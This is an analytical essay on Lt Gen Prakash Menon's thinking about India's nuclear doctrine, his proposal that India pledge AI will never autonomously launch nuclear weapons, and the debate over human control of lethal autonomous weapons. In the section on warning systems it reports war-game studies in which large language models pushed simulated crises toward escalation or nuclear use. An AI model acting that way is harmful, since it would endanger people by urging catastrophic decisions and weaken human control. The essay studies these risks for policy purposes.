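# Lt Gen Prakash Menon on military AI, autonomous weapons and India's choices

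## Prakash Menon's career and his view of nuclear weapons

Prakash Menon is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army and a former military adviser in India's National Security Council Secretariat, the office that serves the prime minister and senior ministers on security questions. He now directs the Strategic Studies Programme at the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank in Bengaluru. His central proposal on artificial intelligence is that India should declare that AI will never launch the country's nuclear weapons autonomously. He made it in *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch nuclear weapons*, a column that the Indian news site ThePrint published on 16 May 2023.

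Menon's biographies mention no training in computing. His background is nearly forty years in the military, about six more in the secretariat, and a long study of how India and Pakistan might fight a war without it turning nuclear. Much of his thinking about AI follows from his earlier views on nuclear weapons.

### Career

According to the Takshashila Institution's profile, *Lt General (Dr) Prakash Menon*, Menon joined the army in 1972, commanded counter-insurgency operations in central, north and south Kashmir, served as Major General Staff of Northern Command, which runs operations in Jammu and Kashmir, and was commandant of the National Defence College in New Delhi. He retired in 2011 but stayed in government, first as Military Adviser and Secretary to the Government of India and from 2015 as an Officer on Special Duty in the National Security Council Secretariat. Takshashila later recruited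 him to head a new programme, according to its announcement, *Gen Prakash Menon is Takshashila's first Director of Strategic Studies*.

His biographies differ slightly on his years in government. Asia Centre Bangalore (2024), a think tank that reprints his columns, says his second post ended in 2017. The Toda Peace Institute's short profile, *Prakash Menon*, lists him as military adviser continuously from May 2011 to 2017, although it also says he retired in October 2011. He probably moved to the secretariat while still a serving officer, changed title in 2015 and left in 2017.

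Menon's readers disagree about how close his work as military adviser brought him to nuclear decisions. Arjun Subramaniam (2019), a retired air vice marshal who reviewed Menon's book *The Strategy Trap* for the *Journal of Defence Studies*, places him in the inner circle of national security decision-making and thinks this made him write cautiously. Bharat Karnad (2023), in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, maintains that the military adviser has never had any part in nuclear decisions. Neither cites a document as evidence. A 2024 column by Menon gives weak support to Karnad's view. In it, Menon guessed at the membership of the Executive Council, the body that would carry out an order to launch. He named the service chiefs and the heads of the defence, atomic energy and weapons-research departments, among others, but not the military adviser. It seems safest to treat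 Menon as a well-placed analyst of India's nuclear policy and not as a witness to its launch procedures.

### India's nuclear doctrine

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A government advisory board released a draft doctrine in August 1999, which the Arms Control Association reprints as *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*. On 4 January 2003, the government's Press Information Bureau (2003) published the shorter version that ministers had agreed on. Menon uses this 2003 text as the reference point for his writing.

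Under No First Use, the best-known part of India's nuclear doctrine, India undertakes to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack on its territory or on Indian forces anywhere. It makes an exception for a major attack with biological or chemical weapons, to which it keeps the option of a nuclear reply. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser whom readers easily confuse with the general, told Shivanand Kanavi (2026) that the arsenal exists primarily to prevent nuclear threats. Kanavi observed that only India and China have declared a No First Use policy.

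Credible minimum deterrence is the idea that India should hold only as many weapons as it needs to make retaliation believable. Massive retaliation is the accompanying threat that India will answer any nuclear first strike with a very large reply that inflicts "unacceptable damage". Only a civilian body, the Political Council under the prime minister, can order that reply. An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out the order. The triad, a force split between aircraft, mobile land-based missiles and vessels at sea, comes from the 1999 draft. The 2003 summary does not mention it.

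A country that promises not to use nuclear weapons first needs forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Suppose, for illustration, that it owns 100 warheads, an attacker can destroy 70 per cent of them, and there is an even chance that the order to retaliate reaches the crews who hold the rest. On average the attacker should expect 15 warheads in return. The defender can double that number by making certain that the order gets through, or by building 100 more warheads, provided the attacker still destroys the same share. A country committed to a minimum arsenal has largely given up the option of building more. It has also given up firing before the enemy's missiles land, which states with a first-use policy can do. It therefore has to rely on the survivability of its weapons and of the people who command them. India's 1999 draft nuclear doctrine called survivability "critical" to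 a policy of retaliation only, and proposed to achieve it through mobility, dispersal, deception and duplicate systems.

Menon thinks India has given more attention to its nuclear weapons than to the system for commanding them. In the same 2024 column, written after India tested a missile carrying several warheads, he pointed out that an enemy who killed the Political Council early in a war could paralyse retaliation, and that No First Use makes this worse because India must wait to be struck first. The 2003 text provides for alternate chains of command, but a second set of leaders helps only if it also survives. Satellites can find underground shelters increasingly easily, and an enemy who finds one can jam its communications. He therefore wanted an airborne command post, hardened against electromagnetic pulse and ready at all hours, with one chain of command in the air and the other underground.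 He conceded that an aircraft can stay in the air only as long as its fuel lasts. The two Boeing 777s that carry Indian leaders have missile defences, but he does not think they amount to a command post.

Menon's worry about satellites may apply to missiles as well as shelters. A 2026 ThePrint article on Chinese forces argues that sensors able to find mobile launchers, combined with precise weapons, would undermine the assumption that enough of an arsenal always survives. If that is right, Menon's airborne post solves only half of the problem, because the missiles would still be vulnerable.

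### Limited war and *The Strategy Trap*

Menon wrote his doctoral thesis at Madras University on limited war and nuclear deterrence between India and Pakistan, and his 2018 book *The Strategy Trap* is on the same subject. In a limited war, B. M. Chengappa (2018) explains in a review of the book, the sides restrict the duration, territory, targets, weapons and forces. India took up the idea after the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani troops and irregulars crossed the Line of Control in Kashmir and India pushed them back without widening the war. India hoped to punish Pakistan for supporting terrorism while stopping well short of the point at which Pakistan would use nuclear weapons.

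Menon accepts that there is room for a limited war with Pakistan but doubts that it would achieve much. According to Tanvi Kulkarni's 2019 review of the book for The Wire, he argues that India has to win the conventional fight while avoiding a nuclear one. These aims conflict because the better India does, the closer Pakistan comes to its nuclear threshold, and in the confusion of battle nobody on either side can be sure where that threshold lies. Each government also relies on a threat that it would be mad to carry out. Pakistan threatens early use of small nuclear weapons against advancing troops, and India threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear use. Menon calls these "competing bluffs". The trap is that a limited war runs a real risk of catastrophe in pursuit of an end to cross-border terrorism, which it is unlikely to achieve.

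Menon recommends that India's army plan to destroy targets from a distance instead of capturing ground, according to the Takshashila Institution's summary of *The Strategy Trap*. The summary also includes his recommendation that political leaders treat putting nuclear weapons on alert as a red line, because events may run out of their control once either side crosses it.

Menon was calmer about China in the book. Subramaniam quotes his judgement that the nuclear relationship is stable because the two countries hold similar views on No First Use, minimum deterrence and "de-mated deployment", the practice of storing warheads apart from their missiles. Subramaniam also complains that Menon avoids the debate inside India over whether No First Use still makes sense. That complaint was fair in 2019, but Menon has since addressed the question directly in his columns, and his position has not changed.

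These views rest on Menon's belief that nuclear weapons have a political use but no military one. In his view, they can stop another state from using or threatening to use its own, but they cannot take a province or win a battle without losses that no one would accept. Menon presents this as the founding belief of Indian policy, and he clearly shares it. Unusually for a general, he therefore distrusts his own profession on the subject. In an April 2024 column on multiple-warhead missiles, he wrote that planning to be hit first goes against everything soldiers learn about the use of force, and he warned India's politicians not to let that instinct take over their thinking.

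### The case against tactical nuclear weapons

Menon's column of 4 April 2023, published six weeks before the one on AI, best shows how he reasons. In it he considers whether India should build tactical nuclear weapons, which are low-yield warheads meant for the battlefield. Russia had just announced that it would station such weapons in Belarus, Pakistan has them, and China may. Their yield is low only relative to other nuclear weapons. The American warhead Menon cites has a yield of five kilotons, about 450 times that of the largest conventional bomb the United States dropped on Afghanistan in 2017, which the Centre for Air Power Studies, or CAPS (2023), puts at 0.011 kilotons.

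Menon does not believe that tactical nuclear weapons would allow a controlled exchange in which each side fires something small, reads the other's intentions and stops. His main reason is that after the first explosion the enemy would still have free will and a full arsenal, and its leaders would be deciding in fear and with poor information. He does not think a strategic conversation can take place under those conditions, so he argues that any nuclear use, however small the warhead, has strategic effects. He allowed that there is some theoretical merit in the opposing argument that a slim hope of limiting a nuclear war is better than none.

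Menon argued that India has in practice kept its use of force against Pakistan so limited in place, time and purpose that no crisis has approached the nuclear threshold. He expected a long confrontation with China, with local flare-ups, because China would need a major war only to seize territory across the Himalayas, which would strain its forces and weaken its position against Taiwan. He thought that even if China dropped its No First Use pledge, India should keep its own as long as it believes that nuclear weapons have no military role.

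The premises about China are weaker. CAPS noted in the same year that China's nuclear capability and positions were changing fast. Chengappa reports that General V. N. Sharma, a former Indian army chief, claimed a Chinese officer threatened to use a tactical nuclear weapon during a border stand-off in 1987–88. One officer's threat is weak evidence of policy, but it counts against the view that nuclear use does not arise on that frontier.

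Menon wrote that India does not need tactical nuclear weapons as long as it holds to No First Use, but this does not follow from the pledge alone. India could keep the pledge and still own small warheads for replying in kind. Menon rejects them because of his view of escalation, and a reader who thinks a nuclear exchange might stay limited has little reason to agree with him.

The gap matters because Menon ends the column by proposing that India replace the word "massive" in its doctrine with "punitive", the term in the 1999 draft, so that it could answer a low-yield attack with less than massive retaliation. He does not discuss which weapons this would require. Karnad argues that punitive retaliation is credible only with a large stock of small warheads, and if he is right, the case against building them fails. Menon could answer that retaliation need not match the attack, and that a few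 ordinary warheads used on military targets would be punitive without being massive. He called the change semantic, but that understates it, since he had described the existing threat as a bluff five years earlier.

Menon shared this view with P. R. Chari, who had already argued in *India's Nuclear Doctrine* (2014) that it was not credible that India would annihilate Pakistan over a small strike on an advancing column. Chari added that for several months of the year the monsoon winds would carry the fallout back over Punjab, Haryana and Delhi. Menon rejects Chari's further conclusion that No First Use itself had emboldened Pakistan, which could sponsor attacks such as the one on Mumbai in 2008 without worrying that India might use nuclear weapons. Chari thought a deliberately vague policy might have served India better. Both men were interpreting India's restraint since the 1998 tests, though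 Menon wrote nine years later and had more crises to consider. He thought nuclear weapons had kept wars small, while Chari thought they had left India unable to punish Pakistan. The record alone cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody knows what Pakistan would have done if India's policy had been vague.

### His published record

Menon's reputation rests on this nuclear work. A review published by the US Army War College lists him among the prominent Indian strategic thinkers that the scholar Rajesh Basrur draws on to explain minimum deterrence. He has published little on AI. Asia Centre Bangalore lists 149 articles by him up to May 2024 (one of them twice), and only the May 2023 column has AI in its title. Most are opinion columns, on subjects from army promotions to the Chinese border. Colleagues at Takshashila have written papers on AI under their own names, but these don't show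 what Menon thinks.

Menon's columns are about a thousand words long and written for a general reader. They make few technical claims, usually about hardware such as missiles and aircraft. He is more comfortable writing about institutions, including the military's education of its own officers.

The same list shows that Menon often calls for declarations. Six of the titles name No First Use. He wanted the pledge extended to space after India shot down a satellite in 2019, suggested during the war in Ukraine that India call on the parties to adopt it, and urged India after the 2023 G20 summit in Delhi to lead the way to a global treaty. His proposal on AI likewise has India renounce something publicly and invite others to do the same. He opened the AI column with the nuclear tests of 1998 and the fighting at Kargil a year later, which he thought the nuclear shadow had contained "to some unknown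 extent".

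## AI and the command of India's nuclear weapons

After discussing Kargil, Menon turns to the technologies he expects to change nuclear forces over the coming decade, including AI, quantum computing, cyber tools, robotics and hypersonic missiles. Most of the column is about how India can keep its ability to retaliate as these arrive. The proposal in the headline takes three short sentences near the end, and Menon hardly argues for it. It makes more sense in the context of the rest of the column, which is largely about keeping India's leaders alive and in touch with their forces.

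### Protecting the leadership

No First Use requires nuclear forces that can survive an attack. Menon thinks the new technologies could make India's forces more or less survivable, since they help attackers and defenders alike, and he expects the race between the two to continue indefinitely. China arms against the United States, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India with Chinese help. He therefore thinks India has to bring the new technologies into its own arsenal without giving up the belief that nuclear weapons have only a political use. He admits that adopting these technologies will take money and foreign partners.

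He then describes a possible attack on India's command, in which the enemy first paralyses communications with a cyber attack and then physically strikes the places from which the leaders expect to operate in a crisis. He wants India to keep strengthening the cyber defences of its nuclear command network, and thinks AI and quantum computing could "play a major role" there. He also wants backup leaders in case of a physical strike. Planners normally assume at least two political leadership groups, he writes, but better surveillance and faster, more accurate weapons make a case for considering three. Ideally, two would be underground and one airborne. If India can manage only two, he recommends one of each. He does not think cost should rule out the aircraft.

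The value of a third group depends on whether anything can disable all three at once. As an illustration, with invented numbers that are not Menon's, if each group independently has a 0.7 chance of surviving the attack, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 with two groups and 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 with three. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a single cyber attack cuts every group off from the forces, regardless of which groups survive, the chance that a surviving group can still reach the forces is 0.9 times each figure.

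| Leadership groups | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that one survives and can reach the forces |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Two | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Three | 0.973 | 0.88 |

The third group adds about six percentage points in either column. The cyber attack takes away more than nine, leaving three groups worse off than two with secure communications. Under such an attack, the probability could never rise above 0.9, however many groups India added. On these numbers, India should fix its communications before it pays for a third group. Menon says that cyber defence must have priority, though he does not compare the two. The assumption of independence also overstates the chance that at least one of two underground groups survives. Sensors that can find one shelter can probably find the other, which is a good reason to put at least one group in the air.

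Menon does not explain who would be in the second and third groups, or how the forces would know whom to obey if two groups survived and lost touch with each other. Having more groups raises the chance that someone can give the order, but also the chance that two people give different orders.

Menon applies the same reasoning to the weapons and would put missile submarines first, then land-based missiles, then aircraft, whose bases are fixed and hard to hide. But submarines receive their orders through ground stations and satellites, which a cyber attack could disable too. He warns India against trying to solve the problem by simply building more warheads.

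### The surprise attack

Menon wants planners to drop the "bolt from the blue" scenario, in which China or Pakistan tries to destroy India's whole arsenal without any major crisis beforehand. He argues that such a strike would be very hard to carry out and that the smoke and fallout would ruin the entire subcontinent and even China. If he is right, India can count on some period of rising tension in which to disperse its leaders and get an aircraft into the air.

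Raja Menon, a retired rear admiral, warns of a disarming strike with conventional weapons in ThePrint's *India's nuclear doctrine was built for 2003* (2026). By his count, China's rocket force has 2,200 conventional missiles, 600 of them hypersonic, under the same command and targeting system as its nuclear ones. This possibility weakens both of Prakash Menon's reasons, because a conventional strike would cause no nuclear winter and precise missiles remove part of the military difficulty.

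His claim about timing is more convincing, since an attack on that scale is hard to imagine outside a crisis. During a crisis, however, such an attack would put India in an awkward position, because No First Use rules out a nuclear reply to conventional missiles. The two men agree that India should protect the weapons themselves by relying more on submarines.

### The pledge itself

Menon then devotes three sentences to AI. He writes that India should declare that it will not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously, that the United States has already made such a declaration, and that this could be another subject for the two countries to work on together. He ends the column by warning India not to let the promises of machines overwhelm human wisdom. A reader who commented under Karnad's reply complained that the American precedent was the only reason Menon gave, which is nearly fair.

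The rest of the column supplies a better reason. Autonomous launch would appeal to a government that wanted to fire in the few minutes before enemy missiles landed, but India's policy is to wait. It would also appeal to a government that expected to lose its leaders in the first strike, the danger that occupies most of Menon's column. A machine that retaliates by itself once everyone in charge is dead, which strategists call a "dead hand", is a cheap answer to that danger. If India renounces it, India must rely on the more expensive answer of protected networks, spare leaders and an aircraft. Menon does not make this connection, but his pledge and his leadership groups depend on each other.

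He does not name the American announcement either, but he probably meant the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. According to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that review promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The American promise is much broader than Menon's, which applies only to the launch, because "informing" also covers systems used to inform a president about what is happening.

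### Karnad's reply

Bharat Karnad replied to the column on his blog on 19 May 2023, three days after it appeared. He was in the group that drafted India's nuclear doctrine in the late 1990s, and he wants a much larger arsenal, with new thermonuclear tests to prove that it works. Karnad objected that AI was still at a formative stage, that nobody yet knew the range of its military uses, and that even the United States and China were wary of judging it too soon. He argued that India had barely started and would be giving up the chance to gain leverage.

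Karnad thinks India has a long habit of overrating its moral influence and making gestures that damage its security. Nehru campaigned in the 1950s against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and India signed the 1963 treaty banning them, which left it with the far more expensive option of testing underground. In 1998 Vajpayee announced a voluntary halt to testing even though, by Karnad's account, the government had been warned that its thermonuclear device was a dud.

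Much of Karnad's criticism is aimed at a proposal Menon did not make. Karnad says Menon urged India to give up AI throughout its nuclear forces and "deterrence infrastructure". Menon asked India to renounce one use of it, and earlier in the same column he suggested using AI to defend the command network. Karnad also says Menon claimed that India's example would be a beacon to other countries and confirm its moral stature. Menon does not say this in the column, in which India follows the United States. The charge would better fit his later call for India to lead the world to a No First Use treaty.

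The argument about leverage is more serious. A bargaining chip is worth something if rivals believe that its owner might use it. A government that refuses to fire first would gain little speed from autonomous launch and would bear the risk of a malfunction, so its threat to build such a system is not very believable. The test ban is a poor parallel for the same reason. India needed tests to have reliable weapons, but Karnad does not say why it needs a machine that can launch them. The obvious purpose would be a dead hand, which he does not mention. The leading powers were also willing to commit themselves on this question. The United States had made its promise the year before, and China joined it in a similar one in 2024.

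Karnad would have had a stronger objection if he had asked where a narrow promise might lead. Once a government has accepted human control of the launch, others can press it to accept human control of the whole command system, as the UN General Assembly was doing by the end of 2025. Karnad worried that foreign audiences would read the column as a hint of government policy. His remark that Menon had no part in nuclear decisions is a reason not to read it that way, but it has no bearing on whether the proposal is good.

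### What the pledge would cover

No outsider could verify whether a system only recommends a launch or can also carry it out. The difference may be a few lines of software, or a setting that an operator can change, on a network that no foreign inspector will ever see. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani note in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, that states design these networks to be isolated and opaque, and that the meaning of "control" and "oversight" is still unsettled.

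No First Use has the same weakness, but a rival can at least look at how India keeps its weapons. As long as India stores its warheads apart from its missiles, people have to put the two together before a launch, so no computer can start a nuclear war on its own. That should reassure Pakistan and China more than any declaration. It will reassure them less as India moves its deterrent to sea, a move Menon supports, because a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads.

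The pledge also does not cover AI used for warning or advice, which is probably where AI will matter most. In another SIPRI study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that discussion of AI in nuclear command focuses on early warning, targeting and decision support, meaning the collection and analysis of information for leaders. All of these come before a launch. A warning system can report an attack that is not happening, or miss one that is. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. An officer with a more impressive system and less time might well believe such an alarm. India could then fire on a false alarm without breaking Menon's pledge, because a human would have given the order.

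Su and colleagues add that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such systems on. They also cite studies and war games in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, pushed simulated crises towards escalation or nuclear use. One of these studies, from 2024, used models that are long out of date, but better models would still have too few real crises to learn from.

India's No First Use policy already limits the harm a false alarm can do. If the government does wait for a nuclear explosion, a warning gives it reason to move its leaders but not to fire. Menon's pledge adds fairly little to that protection, though it would add more if India's policy changed. Su and colleagues warn that a state that doubts its forces would survive may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before anything lands. Raja Menon describes the sort of pressure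 that leads to such a policy, as the time between finding a target and hitting it shrinks to minutes.

If India or Pakistan fired missiles at the other, the side under attack would have only minutes to detect them, decide whether to believe the report and choose a response. With so little time, a leader may have only the machine's output to go on. The danger is greater on the Pakistani side because Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early. An Indian declaration would not bind Pakistan, but India might then find it easier to ask for one in return.

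A crisis could also start with machines unconnected to nuclear weapons. Both countries are adding AI to navigation, targeting and the coordination of drone swarms, according to Khan (2026), and drone incidents across the border have become common. It is often unclear who launched a drone, especially where proxy groups are involved. Khan fears that one government will blame the wrong party for a strike, automated air defences will respond, and the fighting will go further than anyone intended. A promise about nuclear launch would not address the early stages of that sequence. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), by Menon's colleagues at the Takshashila Institution, proposes keeping autonomous weapons out of every country's nuclear force, but that would not address them either.

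Three years before Menon's column, Topychkanov (2020) gathered Indian and Pakistani specialists for a SIPRI volume on the same subject, *Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*.

### What governments have said since

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what Menon had asked of India, and it came partly from China, a rival that India's planners worry about. The commitment has looked weaker since. Saalman found that a 2025 Chinese white paper on arms control returned to an older phrase about human control of "relevant weapon systems", without explicitly mentioning nuclear ones. The Trump administration issued no official posture review in 2025 to confirm or replace the US promise of 2022.

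The UN General Assembly first tried to address AI in nuclear command in late 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The call for published policies is very close to Menon's proposal. The demand for human control and oversight is far broader, and is the kind of measure Karnad objected to.

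The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Britain and France rejected the resolution even though they had promised human control. RSIS reports that they complained the text took no account of how AI might improve nuclear command. Pakistan thought the text too narrow because it left out risks that arise outside command systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit.

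In *India's Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting)* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India accepted that AI in nuclear command raises questions and said India's position was that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. India abstained because states do not yet agree on what the main concepts mean, because AI might benefit nuclear command, and because it did not want to stigmatise a whole technology.

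Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, reads the abstention as a protest against rules that could place an unequal burden on nuclear states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India has often complained about such rules in other negotiations, but it did not mention them when it explained this vote. Going by the reasons it gave, India kept the freedom to use AI that Karnad wanted to protect and came close to making the promise that Menon wanted.

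Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated the position at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026. The Indian news agency IANS, in *India warns of rising global risks as arms control frameworks weaken* (2026), reported him as saying that nuclear decisions would remain firmly under human control. The official text, the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India* (2026), is narrower. It says that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" but does not say which steps leading up to that decision must also stay with people.

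Su and colleagues found that states in general have yet to define those steps, so India is not unusual. In the same month, Saalman complained that India's AI task forces and envoys were reluctant to discuss nuclear applications, let alone make commitments. The uses of AI that she could trace near India's nuclear forces are not closely connected to launching weapons. They include the manufacture of Agni and Prithvi missiles and a management system for the navy's next warships, including nuclear vessels.

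Menon's wording would forbid a "dead hand" system, while Misri's arguably would not. A prime minister worried about losing the country's leaders could switch one on during a crisis, with instructions to fire if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with every leadership group. The government could then maintain that a human had made the decision when the system was switched on. India has given no public sign of wanting such a system, so it would give up very little by adopting Menon's stricter wording.

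## Autonomous weapons and human control

Menon has published little on autonomous weapons beyond his proposal on nuclear launch. The detailed proposals come from his institution, the Takshashila Institution. The main one is *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, published in November 2025. LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select targets and use lethal force without human intervention. The paper's web page names no authors. Menon's colleague Adya Madhavan (2025) had proposed many of the same ideas five months earlier in *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS*.

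### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments discuss LAWS mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS has spent years on a definition. Its *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as a LAWS if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand.

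At the group's last session, in September 2026, delegates asked which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). According to the United Nations transcript, the answer depends on who selects the targets. A drone sent to find and attack tanks is a LAWS because it selects which objects to attack, but a drone sent against a particular formation of tanks that soldiers have already identified may fall outside the definition.

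Takshashila objects that most definitions of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) cover only the highest level of autonomy, so a government can exempt a weapon from any LAWS rules by adding a person who approves the final strike. It wants India to propose a definition based on a weapon's ability to act autonomously. The rules would then still cover a weapon under human control, and that control would be a condition for using it.

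Madhavan cites Israel's Lavender system, which reportedly gives people in Gaza risk scores as potential targets. Officially it only supports human decisions, but sources claimed that the human check took about 20 seconds, which suggests how little human approval can mean. Lavender recommends targets but does not fire at them, so it might also fall outside Takshashila's definition.

The UN definition already partly matches Takshashila's, because it depends on what a weapon can do. A drone able to attack by itself arguably counts as a LAWS even if its operators normally approve each strike. A drone that cannot fire without approval would be a LAWS only under Takshashila's definition.

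### Takshashila's rules

Takshashila worries about what it calls an "autonomy cascade", in which armed forces automate one task after another until people are out of the loop in situations that need their oversight. This can happen even if no single step is reckless. To prevent it, Takshashila ranks systems by their autonomy and destructive potential.

| Risk level | Systems |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons; fully autonomous lethal weapons; "unpredictable" weapons, which can go on learning in critical functions after deployment |
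| High | Swarms; semi-autonomous nuclear weapons; fully autonomous non-lethal systems |
| Medium | Semi-autonomous weapons; the "shooters and sensors" of autonomous systems |

For high-risk systems, Takshashila would have people control the whole process from identifying a target to striking it, and be able to stop it at any point. It would also limit the area and time in which a LAWS may operate, and allow less autonomy to weapons that carry a large explosive payload or can loiter (wait near a target area for something to attack).

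If a crew spots an artillery gun and launches a drone that reaches it five minutes later, the drone hardly loiters. Takshashila would therefore let it navigate and identify the gun by itself, but would still require a designated operator to control the strike. If a drone instead circles over a road for six hours, waiting for a gun to appear, Takshashila would give it no autonomy in attacking.

The longer a drone searches, the more likely it is to choose a wrong target. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone examines one object a minute and mistakes one harmless object in a thousand for a gun. In five minutes it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of choosing a wrong target. In six hours the chance is about 30 per cent, if no real gun turns up first. Madhavan describes the risk as directly proportional to the ability to loiter, which is roughly right while the risk is small. Long endurance is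 dangerous mainly when nobody is watching, because a human operator can use the extra time to look again or to wait until civilians have left.

Takshashila's rule is hardest to follow when the enemy jams the radio link, because the operator can no longer confirm anything and the drone must either give up or attack on its own. Armies want autonomy partly for this situation, which Takshashila does not address. The separate rules for land, sea and air have similar problems. On land, operators would have to confirm each target and check whether enemy soldiers are surrendering. In the air, a designated operator would confirm attacks that might escalate a conflict. At sea, people would oversee every lethal action, especially those by submarines on long missions, but radio barely reaches a submerged vessel.

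The paper also defines LAWS in two ways. The glossary limits the term to weapons that can select targets and use lethal force without human oversight, while the first proposal extends it to partially autonomous weapons that a person oversees. The difference matters because Takshashila wants every country to exclude LAWS from its nuclear forces. Under the wider definition, that would also rule out semi-autonomous nuclear weapons. But Takshashila ranks those as high-risk, and for that category it asks for human control, not prohibition.

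Takshashila calls fully autonomous lethal weapons an unacceptable risk but thinks a ban is improbable. Its position on what India should do in the meantime is less clear. If "unacceptable" means that India should not field such weapons, Takshashila could have recommended that India renounce them now, as Menon did for autonomous nuclear launch. If India may field them within limits on time and area, the risk is acceptable. Takshashila probably objects to using these weapons without human control, a position close to that of many treaty supporters. It also wants India to seek a legally binding instrument, but only after other countries have widely adopted its principles.

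### Why older arms control fits AI badly

Takshashila's doubts about a ban follow Madhavan's comparison with earlier agreements. She finds that governments have controlled weapons in four ways: denying others the technology, as under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; limiting how armies may use a weapon; banning it outright; and capping the number each side may hold, as the United States and Russia did with deployed nuclear warheads.

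None of these approaches suits AI well. It is a dual-use technology, so restricting access to it would also hold back medicine and industry. A ban or a cap would be as hard to verify as Menon's nuclear pledge, since an army could convert ordinary drones into autonomous weapons with a software update. Madhavan cites a UN report suggesting that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have hunted soldiers in Libya without human command. Turkey denied that the drone was operating autonomously, and such an attack can look identical to a human-directed one to an outside observer. The states best able to build LAWS also see great military value in them, while many of the states that want a ban have little need for them.

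Verification may matter less than Madhavan suggests. Governments banned biological weapons even though she rates that ban as the hardest to verify of the agreements she compares. She also rates the weapons' military utility as low, which is probably the better explanation for the ban. She disagrees with Menon about nuclear weapons, whose military utility she rates as high.

In June 2025 she thought the major powers were unlikely to agree on a working definition of LAWS this decade, but they agreed on one fifteen months later. She also expected binding rules only after armies had used LAWS extensively in combat, and advised India to call such rules premature until then. The ban on blinding lasers is a counterexample, because CCW members adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely. Madhavan suggests that the ban succeeded because the lasers had little military value. That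 may be so, but it is hardly a reason to wait, because armies will be harder to persuade once they have built their plans and factories around a weapon.

### India's official position

According to Madhavan, India's government also considers a binding treaty premature and existing humanitarian law adequate. It is willing to make commitments that are not legally binding. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) said India could support a "politically binding instrument". He wanted agreement on definitions first, opposed stigmatising technologies that help developing countries, and suggested that such technologies could improve compliance with the laws of war. Meghna Pradhan, in MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, likewise describes India as favouring flexible, voluntary commitments that include human accountability.

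India's votes at the UN have shifted a little. In November 2024 it abstained on a General Assembly resolution on LAWS, and the Permanent Mission of India complained that parallel talks outside the CCW duplicated effort. A year later India voted for the next resolution, and the mission acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to address its concerns. India still regarded the CCW as the right forum, so the vote does not show that it now wants a treaty.

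India did not endorse the declarations from the first two REAIM summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Neither declaration was legally binding, so the view that a treaty is premature cannot explain India's refusal. A more likely reason is its dislike of rules drawn up by smaller groups of states. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in June 2026 that an Indian representative had warned a UN session about the risks of running the LAWS talks alongside a growing number of such initiatives.

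India and Takshashila differ most over what human control requires. Takshashila wants a person to confirm the target when it appears. In September 2025 the expert group was considering the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". India (2025) told the group that the phrase did not imply continuous human involvement while a weapon operates, and that decisions made during design, programming and mission planning should be enough. On that view, the engineers who trained the six-hour drone to recognise guns and the officers who drew its patrol area may already have exercised all the control required.

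India's view has some precedent, because many homing missiles fly unsupervised after launch. But such a missile usually flies for only minutes, towards a target its crew chose. The longer a weapon operates, the less its planners could have known about what it would encounter, so Takshashila has the better argument about long flights.

### The case for a treaty

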